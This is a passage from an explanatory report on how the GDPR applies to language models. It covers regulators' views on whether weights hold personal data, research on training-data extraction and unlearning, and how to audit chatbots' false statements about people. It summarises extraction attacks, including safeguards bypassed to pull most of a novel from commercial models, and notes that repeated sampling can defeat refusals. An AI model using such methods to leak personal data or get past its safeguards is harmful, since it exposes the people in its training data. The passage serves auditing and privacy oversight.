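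The authority's finding meant that a business could lawfully use a model even if its developer had trained it unlawfully, and that people's rights to access, correct and erase data would cover a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not the model. The authority accepted that the GDPR applies to training and to answers. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called the finding controversial, although Denmark's authority had taken a similar position in 2023.

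The argument from tokens is weak because computers store every text as numbers, and nobody concludes that a digital phone book contains no phone numbers. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) agrees with OpenAI that models don't contain bit-by-bit copies of their training data, but counts a text as memorised if someone can get the model to generate a very close copy. That seems the more useful test. The argument from effort is better, but it applies more to outsiders than to the developer, which already has the weights, the training data and engineers who can run the comparison.

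### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejected any general answer to whether trained models contain personal data. Training can leave personal data "absorbed" in a model's weights, and information can relate to a person even when encoded, so authorities have to examine each model individually.

A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data about any person in its training set is "insignificant", both through direct access to the model and through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Assessing this likelihood means taking into account every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

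The word "any" makes this test demanding. A company cannot pass it by showing that its model reproduces few phone numbers on average, because the model may still reproduce one person's number every time.

The case of famous people is simpler. The EDPB wrote that a model cannot be anonymous if its developer designed it to supply personal data from training when someone asks about a specific person. OpenAI had told the Garante that its models refuse requests for private information except about public figures. A chatbot that gives a politician's date of birth without searching the web is probably drawing on its training, and politicians have data protection rights too. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) says that models store facts, including facts about people, and that memorising some of them word for word is useful. It is hard to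 see how a general chatbot's model could be anonymous by the EDPB's standard.

The amount of testing required depends on who can access the model. A model that anyone can download needs to resist more kinds of attack than one that only a company's employees can use. Output filters can reduce the personal data users obtain through queries, but they don't prevent someone who has the weights from extracting it.

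If a company proves that its model is anonymous, the EDPB agrees with Hamburg on the main consequence, that unlawful training should not affect the model's later use. They disagree mostly about whether the company has to prove anonymity first. Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) has also moved away from the Hamburg view. When it opened a consultation on AI models in July 2025, it stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025).

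### How researchers measure extraction

In the usual test, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains. Fifty tokens is a few lines of text, so an exact match is rarely a coincidence.

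Most studies run this test once per passage with greedy decoding, in which the model chooses the most probable token at every step and so gives the same answer every time. Chatbots usually pick at random among the more probable tokens instead, so their answers vary.

Hayes and colleagues give an example in which greedy decoding misses a memorised passage. Pythia 12B, an open model, ranked the correct token first for the first 36 steps of the continuation, but second at the next step. Greedy decoding therefore chose the wrong token and never returned to the passage, and repeating the test would have produced the same output. With random sampling, the model produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

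Random sampling requires a different calculation. If one query returns a text with probability *p*, it fails to return it with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent queries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of getting the text at least once is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose *p*, the chance that one query returns the text, is 0.001. The chance that 1,000 queries all fail to return it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Reaching 95% takes 2,995 queries.

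A test with one query per text can therefore be very misleading. If a model has memorised 10,000 people's phone numbers, and a single query has a probability of *p* = 0.001 of returning the right one, a tester who queries once for each will recover about ten and may report a leak rate of 0.1%. Someone who queries 1,000 times for each will recover about 6,300. Hayes and colleagues add that people can often check a phone or card number by other means, so they can tell which of the model's many answers is right.

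A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate *p* by multiplying those of the correct tokens, instead of sending thousands of queries. The formula then gives the chance that the passage appears at least once in a given number of queries. Hayes and colleagues checked this by having Pythia 6.9B generate 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the results matched the formula.

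The same arithmetic applies to safety audits. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in 1,000 attempts, a test that tries each request once will probably record a refusal, but a persistent user has a good chance of getting the instructions.

### The first experiments

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They had it generate a large amount of text, picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses. OpenAI helped them check the passages against the training set, which outsiders did not have. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that later work found extraction rises with model size and with repetition in the training data.

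ChatGPT at first looked safer because fine-tuning had trained it to converse instead of continuing web pages. In November 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues reported that an unusual kind of prompt made it reproduce training text. They spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. OpenAI kept its training data secret, so they checked ChatGPT's output against a large collection of web text they had assembled. This check could miss memorised passages that were not in the collection, but a long exact match was good evidence of memorisation.

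The experiment showed that fine-tuning had hidden memorised text without removing it. An auditor who had asked ChatGPT only ordinary questions would have seen very little of that text. Five months later, OpenAI told the Garante that it had trained its models not to give out private information. This training may well have protected people in practice, but it is weak evidence of what the weights contained.

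### Email addresses and phone numbers

More recent studies have tested models directly for personal details. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) used the Pythia models, whose training text is public. Their software flagged possible email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in that text. They checked 1,750 of these by hand and found 483 were genuine, then gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each detail.

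The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion weights, completed 66 of the 483 exactly, or 13.6%. The smallest, with 160 million, completed 2.7%. The largest model reproduced about 20% of the email addresses but only 3–5% of the phone numbers. The researchers estimate that the training text contains 12.6 million email addresses, counting repeats. If the 20% rate held for all of them, the largest model could complete about 2.5 million, but this is only a rough guess because the sample is so small.

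*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that such results overstate memorisation. If the prompt mentions Anna Rossi and her employer, a model can guess anna.rossi@ followed by the company's domain without having seen the address. The researchers ran tests in 32 languages on models trained on public multilingual data. The largest model correctly completed about 1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers. When it completed an email address correctly, the prompt already contained 90% of the address on average, compared with 50% when it failed. Some of the phone numbers it got right differed by only a digit or two from a fax number in the prompt. When the researchers excluded prompts with strong hints, the success rate fell almost to zero.

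This is a serious objection to the Pythia figures, because Subramani and colleagues did not control for hints. The models may still have memorised some of the addresses, even ones they could have guessed. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a test without such hints, in which researchers prompted GPT-J-6B, an older open model, 5,000 times without naming anyone. On average over three runs, the answers contained 374 different email addresses that appear in the emails of the energy company Enron, which were part of the training data. A few may have been lucky guesses, because company addresses follow a pattern and some names are common. Luo and colleagues also tried generic requests on their models and recovered very little, so the result depends on the model and its data.

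Whether a model memorized Anna Rossi's address or guessed it matters less to her than to researchers, because a correct guess still reveals her address to a stranger. The EDPB likewise counts data that someone obtains from a model by statistical inference, even if the data is inaccurate. The distinction matters to an auditor because removing Anna's address from the next training set will not stop a model from guessing it.

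### Whole books from commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, measuring how much of a book each model reproduced in long, nearly exact stretches. The table shows each model's best single run for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
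|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Hamburg's authority had argued that extraction typically takes a targeted attack, but two of these companies' models reproduced most of a novel without one. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so the researchers learned that its safeguards worked better against their method, but not how much of the book was in its weights. They warned against using their figures to rank the models because they had used different settings for each.

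Harry Potter is an extreme case, since copies and quotations of it are all over the web. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less of the text. A model is far less likely to reproduce a private person's address that appears on one web page. Still, the experiments undermine the claim that training necessarily turns text into general patterns from which nobody can recover the original.

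### Ruling out lucky guesses

As with membership inference, a fair test needs similar text that the model was not trained on. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended.

When the model had to complete only ten tokens, it got 7.54% of the training passages right. The test's error rate, calculated from newer passages that the model could not have memorised, was 1.84%, about a quarter as high. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The longer test found fewer matches, but almost all of them were good evidence of memorisation.

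This is awkward for personal data, because a phone number or email address is often only about ten tokens long and a tester can't make it longer. The best alternative is to test how often the model completes invented or newly issued numbers in the same format.

Cooper and colleagues then applied the formula for repeated queries to whole books. They counted a passage of *The Da Vinci Code* as memorised if Llama 3.1 70B gave it a higher probability than any passage in a newer book by the same author, excluding that book's quotations from older works. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel. But only 12.3% of the novel consisted of passages that someone had at least a 95% chance of extracting word for word within 100,000 queries.

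Some of the remaining passages had a probability near 10⁻²¹. At 1,000 queries a second, extracting one of them by random sampling would take almost seven times the age of the universe. The researchers therefore propose reserving the term "extractable memorisation" for text that people could realistically extract.

The other passages may pass the EDPB's test today because nobody is reasonably likely to make that many queries, but better search methods could change that. Cooper and colleagues cite a method that extracts some low-probability passages with about as much compute as 20 ordinary samples. An auditor who relies only on random sampling may therefore underestimate the risk of extraction.

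### What a failed attempt proves

A failed extraction attempt shows only that one method did not work within a certain number of tries. If an auditor sends a prompt 1,000 times and never gets a woman's phone number, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the chance of getting it on any one try is below 0.3%. That limit applies only to that prompt and those settings, and a different prompt might return the number immediately.

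Cooper and colleagues stress that failing to extract a text from a model is not evidence that the text was absent from the training data. The EDPB similarly wrote that passing a test against known attacks shows only that the model resists those attacks. For example, ChatGPT would have passed many tests in early November 2023 but failed a new one a few weeks later.

Better access makes a failure more informative.

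| What the auditor has | What the auditor can do | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A user account | Query the chatbot and look for known personal data | Filters or refusals may be hiding memorised text |
| Token probabilities | Calculate *p* for a known text | Other prompts may give a higher *p* |
| The weights | Run the model without outside filters and try many settings | Refusals learned in training remain, and the auditor may not know which texts to try |
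| The weights and training data | Draw a random sample of personal details from the data and test each one in its original context | Details outside the sample and new methods of extraction |

Access to the training data is especially valuable because it gives testers both the prompts and the answers. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) notes that testers who have the text that preceded a personal detail recover more than those who know only the person's name. A tester with only an account has to guess what the model may have memorised and then find out whether the answer is real. According to the paper on the GPT-J experiment, a model asked to continue a sentence about sending an email will almost always write something that looks like an address, whether or not the address exists.

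An auditor with access to the training data can also check whether the model reveals details about the people most at risk. A random sample of 10,000 email addresses may miss the few that appear on thousands of pages, which the model is most likely to have memorised. The auditor should test some of those addresses separately, along with details that would do particular harm if revealed, such as the home addresses of people in hiding.

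Membership inference can help an auditor choose what to test. But a model can contain traces of a text that nobody can extract, so a positive result doesn't answer the EDPB's question.

### The evidence a company should hold

A company that claims its model is anonymous needs more than test results. The EDPB wants authorities to check whether its documents include:

- the DPIA, or the reasons for deciding that none was necessary, and any advice from the company's data protection officer
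- the sources of each dataset, including relevant web addresses, and what the company did to limit personal data from each
- the measures it took during training and the attacks it expected them to prevent
- the amount of training data relative to the number of weights, with an analysis of how this affects the model
- results of tests against extraction, membership inference and other main attacks
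- what it told its customers about the remaining risk

The training measures the EDPB mentions include differential privacy, which adds calculated noise to limit how much any one record can affect the weights. It is one of the few safeguards with a mathematical guarantee, but a strong guarantee usually makes the model less capable. Authorities should also look for code reviews or similar checks confirming that engineers built the model as the documents describe.

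The EDPB doesn't specify how many queries a model must withstand or what value of *p* counts as insignificant. Hayes and colleagues also decline to set a limit, because people may be much more willing to tolerate the extraction of a stock phrase than a phone number. An auditor and a developer should therefore agree on a limit before testing, since it would be too easy to pick one that the model meets after seeing the results. If they choose a 95% chance of extraction within 100,000 queries, the model fails if *p* is above about 0.00003 for any personal detail.

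### What courts have decided

No known court ruling has decided whether a language model's weights are personal data. The EU Court of Justice came fairly close in September 2025, in a ruling on informing people about recipients of their data. It held that data in which codes replace names is personal data for a recipient only if that recipient has reasonable means of identifying the people. By analogy, a model's weights could be personal data for the developer, which has the training data, but not for a small business that downloads them. The analogy fails when the model outputs memorised text that includes a name, because the business can then identify the person without further information.

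Copyright judges have dealt with memorisation more directly. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court held in November 2025 that song lyrics memorised inside a model can be infringing copies, as can the model's outputs. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues. It is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that tokenising data dematerialises it, although it doesn't interpret the GDPR. A model that can contain song lyrics can presumably also contain sentences about people.

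Two 2025 US judgments, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, held that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, within limits. Both judges noted that the plaintiffs had presented no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books to a legally significant extent. Ahmed and colleagues' experiments on commercial models came later that year.

The authors in those cases had to supply the evidence themselves, but under the GDPR the company has to. The EDPB wrote that if an authority can't confirm from the documents and other evidence that a company took effective measures to make its model anonymous, it can find a breach of the accountability principle, even if nobody has extracted any personal data from the model.

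## Testing what a chatbot says about people and whether errors can be corrected

A chatbot's answers are often about real people. Even Hamburg's privacy authority, which argued that models store no personal data, accepted that the GDPR applies to what a chatbot writes. A company can therefore be responsible for a false statement about someone even if it does not appear in the model's training data.

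### What the accuracy principle requires

The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires reasonable steps rather than perfection, and the standard depends on how a company uses the data. For example, an archive can keep a person's address from 1950 unchanged, but a debt collector needs the current one.

Much of the argument about chatbots is therefore about purpose. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce acknowledged in May 2024 that OpenAI processes data to train a language model, not necessarily to provide accurate information, and that a model built on probabilities will sometimes produce made-up answers. But the taskforce also said that users will probably take ChatGPT's answers as fact, "including information relating to individuals, regardless of their actual accuracy", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*.

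The taskforce wanted OpenAI to explain how ChatGPT produces text and to state clearly that the text may be biased or invented. It concluded that these measures help users avoid misreading the output but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (quoted in Varley, 2024, *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*).

The distinction makes sense from the point of view of the person described. A warning may make an employer more careful when asking ChatGPT about a job applicant, but the applicant never sees the warning, and it doesn't correct a false answer. The taskforce did not specify an acceptable error rate, so developers know that a disclaimer is not enough but don't know how accurate their chatbots must be.

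### The case against treating answers as records

Techdirt's *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn't Store Your Data?* argued that the privacy group noyb went too far in its 2024 complaint about ChatGPT's errors. The objection is serious because a chatbot has no date-of-birth field to correct and may give a different date each time someone asks. On this view, calling the answer an inaccurate record misunderstands the product.

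OpenAI told the Garante something similar. It said users had been told since launch, through notices, articles and a pop-up window, not to treat ChatGPT as an accurate source. It added that no language model could be 100% accurate, and that the company was improving accuracy to make ChatGPT more useful, not because anyone should rely on it.

This argument is convincing for some requests. Someone who asks for a comic poem about her brother's birthday doesn't expect a reliable biography. The argument is much less convincing when someone types a man's name and asks who he is, because the user only wants facts. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* also weakens the argument. It explains that models may learn from personal information to recognise public figures, and that this helps them give more accurate answers.

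The disagreement is about whether the developer's general purpose or the user's particular one determines how accurate the output must be. Canadian regulators faced the same question under their own laws. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the federal commissioner and three provincial authorities examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI described its purpose as producing relevant text by predicting the next word. The regulators instead considered the uses of ChatGPT that OpenAI allowed, which included supporting decisions about jobs as long as a human reviewed them. They reasoned that a wedding speech doesn't need to be as accurate as an assessment of a job application.

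Quebec's authority nevertheless found no breach of Quebec's accuracy rule, which applies only when a company uses information to make a decision about someone. The GDPR's accuracy rule has no such restriction, so the argument that a chatbot's answers are not records has less support under EU law than under Quebec law.

### A birth date and an invented crime

noyb has brought two complaints that test the principle on individual errors. It filed the earlier one with Austria's authority on 29 April 2024, over a wrong date of birth and OpenAI's failure to give the person access to the data behind it. A date of birth is a good test because it is short, easy to verify and either right or wrong. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

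noyb's procedural record, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, is mostly about which authority should handle the case. The Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement in May 2024, and in June OpenAI sent the complainant a further reply, which noyb considered incomplete. In January 2025 Ireland's DPC passed the complaint to one of its complaint-handling units. The case was still pending in late 2025, and no outcome is publicly known.

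The later complaint concerns a far more harmful error. A Norwegian man with no public role asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), ChatGPT falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. It correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and the number of sons he had. The man contacted OpenAI, which sent him a template reply.

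On 20 March 2025 noyb asked Norway's authority to order OpenAI to delete the answer and fine-tune the model to stop it producing false results about him. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggested a fine. It tried to keep the case in Norway by arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office employed mostly sales staff and did not control the model. The argument failed, and by 30 June 2025 the DPC was the lead authority. In November 2026, about 20 months after filing the case, noyb still listed it as pending.

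One saved conversation can prove that ChatGPT made a false statement, but not how often it would have repeated the statement or why the answer contained true details. The model may have learned something about the man's family, or it may have guessed, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. An auditor could test this by asking the same question about a few hundred invented Norwegian names. If the model often set stories about murdered children in Trondheim, the match would look more like chance.

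That test would have been most useful on the original model. Before noyb filed the complaint, OpenAI released a new model that could search the web, and ChatGPT stopped telling the story. noyb attributes the change to web search. If so, the new model might still produce something similar when it doesn't search, so an auditor should ask the question with search on and with it off.

### What became of Italy's accuracy charge

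The Garante charged OpenAI with breaching the accuracy principle because ChatGPT was producing inaccurate answers on 30 March 2023, but it never ruled on the charge or fined the company for it. Some summaries of the Garante's ChatGPT decision wrongly list inaccurate answers among the breaches it found. The list of breaches in the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma's *Sentenza*, the judgment that annulled the decision, correctly leaves accuracy out.

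The Garante described the legal question as far from resolved, concluded that it had no competence over this part of the case, and sent the file to Ireland. Confusion about whether it had already established a violation is understandable, because it also wrote, a little loosely, that "the violation" should be classed as continuing.

OpenAI's defence helped produce that result. The company had told the Garante that its models and accuracy safeguards were, by their nature, in constant development. The Garante took this as a sign that the alleged breach was still under way on 15 February 2024, when Ireland's DPC became the lead authority. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that the EDPB's taskforce had likewise said pending cases about continuing breaches "should be transferred" to the lead authority.

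Accuracy is therefore one of the few parts of the case that the Garante and the court agreed should be handled in Ireland. No Irish ruling on accuracy is publicly known.

### What OpenAI had measured

The Garante recorded OpenAI's claim that a November 2023 study found ChatGPT had the lowest rate of "hallucinations", or invented statements, among the main AI services. The Garante did not discuss what the study measured.

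The Canadian regulators asked OpenAI for any internal analysis of how accurate its models were about people. OpenAI pointed them to an outside study that gave ChatGPT a 3% hallucination rate. That study tested how often models invented information when summarising a document they had just been given, which is much easier than answering questions about a person without a source document. When the regulators pressed further, OpenAI confirmed that it had not assessed the general accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's output about individuals.

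OpenAI's other tests gave little reason for confidence. Across nine subjects such as history and science, GPT-4 was about 70–80% accurate, and GPT-3.5 averaged 19 percentage points lower. OpenAI objected that these results did not represent the system's overall accuracy or its accuracy about people. The objection was fair, but it meant OpenAI had no figure for accuracy about people.

The regulators also tested ChatGPT between November 2023 and May 2024. The warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes appeared in small grey type at the bottom of the page, away from the answer. Some answers contained their own caveats, but these could disappear later in the conversation. Asking a chatbot to check its own answer is a poor way to verify it. In one test, ChatGPT wrongly said an academic was part of a research project, then reaffirmed this when the tester asked for confirmation.

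OpenAI has since published results for questions about people. Its PersonQA test asks models about publicly known facts without letting them search the web. Accuracy ranged from 15.5% for a small open model to 70% for GPT-4.5, with an average of 41%. OpenAI used different tests for GPT-5-Thinking, a 2025 model. When the model wrote short biographies, its hallucination rate was 3.7% without web search and 1.0% with it.

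The two sets of figures come from different tasks, so they can't be compared directly, but the improvement is probably real. Neither task would have caught the Norwegian error, because testers need known answers to check against and so ask about people with a public record. For someone with almost no public record, the right answer is usually "I don't know", and an auditor has to test separately whether the model gives it.

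### What each remedy changes

OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that when someone requests a correction, it first verifies that the information relates to that person, then checks whether the model produces the claim. It considers the details of the case, including whether the person is a public figure. If the claim is wrong, OpenAI may try to fine-tune the model. If that doesn't work, it adds the person's name or other verified information to a blocklist, and filters then stop ChatGPT from answering questions about it or displaying it.

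More recently, OpenAI has begun steering ChatGPT towards a web search when someone asks about a person who has requested a correction. The company can also block a single detail about a public figure without blocking everything else about them. When someone requests deletion, it blocks the information and filters it out of future training.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
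| Fine-tuning | The model's weights, usually only slightly | The original training text, and possibly the model's answers to differently worded questions |
| Blocklist filter | Whether a question or answer gets through | The weights and the training text |
| Steering towards web search | The text the model reads before it answers | The weights, and any answer given without a search |
| Exclusion from future training | The data for later models | The current model |

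Fine-tuning is the only one of these that changes the current model, and it is also the hardest to check. Even if OpenAI trained the model to answer a dozen questions about the man in Trondheim correctly, the model might still repeat the murder story when someone asks about notorious crimes in the city. An auditor should test the model on questions that the company did not use for the correction, and check that it hasn't started making new errors about other people.

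A blocklist is more predictable but much cruder. If it contains the name Marco Rossi, it may block harmless answers about anyone with that name. It may also miss a misspelling, a nickname, or a description that identifies the man without naming him. An auditor should test all of these cases.

Filters are still a reasonable remedy for some people. The man in Trondheim would probably rather have ChatGPT refuse to discuss him than call him a murderer. The Canadian regulators accepted that blocking might sometimes be the only practical alternative to correction. They were less satisfied with OpenAI's practice of neither correcting nor blocking information when it can't verify that the information belongs to the person asking. The company gave them no figures on how often that happens.

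A complaint that the Data Protection Commission (DPC) settled shows how limited an exclusion from future training can be. The DPC's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a person who asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data it had used for training, then complained to the Dutch authority. OpenAI answered that its training data has no index of people. It could search for a specific identifier such as an email address, but this would not find every passage about the person. It searched for the complainant's verified email address and found nothing.

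OpenAI also promised to filter the complainant's verified personal data from future training and not to train on content from their account. A filter that looks for an email address won't remove a news story that mentions only the person's name. The DPC treated the complaint as resolved after the complainant did not reply to its last message. The record mentions no independent check of the search or the promised filter.

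Excluding text from training doesn't necessarily delete it. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it keeps raw, unfiltered web data and moves old datasets to a restricted archive once it no longer needs them for training. A person who wants their data erased would therefore need to ask about the archive as well as the next model.

### Attempts to make a model forget

The most direct way to remove a fact from a model is to delete it from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. For a frontier model, this is far too expensive to do for each request. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it can't simply reverse the original training, because each adjustment to the weights depends on all the earlier ones and nobody records which text caused which change.

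Researchers have therefore developed cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning. A typical method trains the model further so that it does badly on the chosen facts but as well as before on everything else. The facts can then seem to be gone in an ordinary test, so researchers have tried to recover them.

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023), Patil, Hase and Bansal edited individual facts out of GPT-J, an older open model. Their attacks recovered the deleted answers 38% of the time. An attack counted as successful if the right answer was among a limited number of candidates. Some attacks looked for traces of the answer inside the model, and others rephrased the question.

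Deeb and Roger used a stricter test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They took a model that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the others, which could not be inferred from the retraining facts. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy, which strongly suggests that most of the information was still in the weights. They also warned that researchers may overestimate unlearning if they test it on facts added in late fine-tuning rather than facts learned in pre-training.

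Knowledge that a model was made to forget can even return by accident. Companies often store a model's weights with fewer digits, a process called quantization, to make the model cheaper to run. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues examined unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but 83% after the researchers quantized the weights to four bits each.

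These experiments used open models much smaller than today's frontier models, and newer methods may work better. Still, a developer that says it has removed a fact from a model should provide the results of attempts to recover it, including tests on the compressed version if customers use that version. The developer must run most of these tests itself or give an auditor access to the weights.

Unlearning is also poorly suited to correcting invented claims. The murder story was probably not a memorised passage that someone could find and remove. It would make more sense to train the model to say that it doesn't know who the man is.

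### Sexualised images of real people

Correction is even less useful when the answer is an image, as with the sexualised images of real people, including children, apparently made with Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission questioned X for several weeks after the first media reports, then opened an inquiry in February 2026. The inquiry covers both the creation of the images and their publication on X. No decision is publicly known.

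The DPC is examining whether X complied with the GDPR's general principles, had a legal basis, built data protection into the product, and carried out any DPIA it needed. Accuracy is one of the general principles, but the announcement doesn't single it out. A fake nude can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake, so labelling it as AI-generated would not prevent the harm. Deleting the image from X doesn't remove copies people have already saved.

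An auditor would therefore want evidence about prevention: what X tested before it released the feature, when it turned on each safeguard, and how many requests the safeguards blocked or let through. Consenting adults can supply photos for some tests. Testers can't try to produce sexual images of children, because making them is a crime in many countries, but they could disconnect the image generator and check whether the system rejects the request.

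### How many clean answers are enough

Suppose OpenAI tells the man in Trondheim that it has fixed the error, and an auditor asks ChatGPT about him 300 times without getting a false accusation. As with repeated extraction attempts, if *p* is the true rate of false accusations and the answers are independent, the chance of *n* clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result. When *p* is small, that rate is approximately:

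*p* = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, 300 answers without a false accusation put the 95% upper bound on the rate of false accusations at about 1%. If 1,000 people a year asked about the man, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost ten false accusations a year.

| Clean answers in a row | Rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | Above about 10% |
| 300 | Above about 1% |
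| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Above about 0.01% |

If one of the 300 answers is false, the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%. The auditor can't discard that answer as a fluke to keep the 1% bound.

Error-free answers after a correction also mean little if nobody measured the error rate beforehand. If ChatGPT had accused the man in 5% of its answers, 300 answers without the accusation would be strong evidence that something had changed. At a rate of 0.5%, there would be a 22% chance of getting 300 such answers even if OpenAI had done nothing. The public documents in the Norwegian case don't give an earlier rate.

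Independent answers are harder to get than the formula implies. With greedy decoding, asking the same question 300 times provides little more information than asking it once. Random sampling helps, but 300 answers to one wording are still weak evidence about other wordings. The model might correctly say who a man is but invent a crime when asked why he was in the news.

An auditor could use 30 differently worded questions and ask each ten times. If answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, the 300 answers contain less information than 300 independent ones. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent answers with this formula:

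*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of answers per question and *r* measures how closely those answers agree, from 0 for no connection to 1 for complete agreement. With *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.5, the 300 answers provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If all 300 are clean, the auditor can't estimate *r* from them, so it is safer to assume a high value or write more questions.

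The bound also applies only to the kinds of question in the test. For the Norwegian complaint, the test should include questions in Norwegian and English, with web search on and off, and some leading questions that invite a false answer, such as a request for details of the complainant's trial. The auditor should report results for the leading questions separately, because people probably ask them less often but they may produce false answers much more often. Asking once about each of 300 different people would instead measure the average error rate, which could be low even if the chatbot accuses one person every time.

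A model update weakens even a well-designed test, because the result applies only to the version tested. If OpenAI replaces the model after 150 of the 300 questions, the auditor has two tests with an upper bound of about 2% each, and only the later one describes the current product. Changing the filters or the search system can have the same effect, even if the model's name stays the same. The auditor should record the date, version and settings for every answer, ask the company to announce changes during the test, and repeat the test after each update. Keeping some questions secret also helps, because a company that has seen them all can correct those answers without fixing the rest of the problem.

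## Ordering changes and checking that they were made

A test can show that a chatbot gives false answers or lets children use it, but it doesn't oblige the company to fix the problem. European authorities have obtained changes by stopping a service, by going to court, and by talking to companies before they launch a product. Finding out afterwards whether a company made the change has proved harder. The clearest published example of a follow-up is Italy's second examination of Replika's age checks.

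### The emergency stop in Italy

After the Garante's emergency order of 30 March 2023, OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, held a video call with the Garante's board on 5 April, and by 7 April had asked it to lift the order. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, the first seven of which were due by 30 April. The Garante would suspend the emergency order from the day OpenAI met those seven.

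OpenAI replied on 28 April that it had met all seven requirements, and reopened ChatGPT in Italy the same day. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali set out the company's answers in a later decision, which has since been annulled.

| Condition | Deadline | What OpenAI told the Garante |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain the training to users and non-users | 30 April | It had published a privacy policy on training |
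| 2. Let users and non-users object to training on data from third parties | 30 April | It had added a form for objections and deletion requests, alongside an email address |
| 3. Let people correct false output about them, or erase the data if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | It was still researching correction; people could use the form or write an email |
| 4. Show users the privacy notice before they sign up or return | 30 April | It had put links on the home, login and sign-up pages, and a pop-up for existing users |
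| 5. Stop relying on contract as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | It had chosen legitimate interests |
| 6. Let users opt out of training on their data | 30 April | It had added a form |
| 7. Exclude minors with an age gate, going by the age they declare | 30 April | It blocked under-13s and admitted 13- to 17-year-olds who confirmed that a parent had agreed |
| 8. Submit a plan for real age verification | 31 May, to start by 30 September | It listed options on 31 May and chose a provider on 29 September |
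| 9. Run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | It had run newspaper items and a web page, and proposed a video |

Two of OpenAI's first seven answers don't quite match the conditions. The seventh condition called for an age gate that kept out all minors, but OpenAI admitted teenagers who said a parent had agreed. The Garante may not have objected much, because it was willing to accept teenagers with a parent's consent under the eighth condition. The other mismatch concerned correction requests, which OpenAI could receive but could not yet reliably carry out.

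Anyone with a browser could check the notices, the links and the age gate, but not whether OpenAI acted on objections submitted through the forms. A company can accept an objection and never pass it to the engineers who prepare the training data, and the person who objected would see the same confirmation message either way. The order did not require an inspection before ChatGPT could return. The Garante asked OpenAI to report what it had done and kept the right to intervene again if the measures fell short.

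### The disputed information campaign

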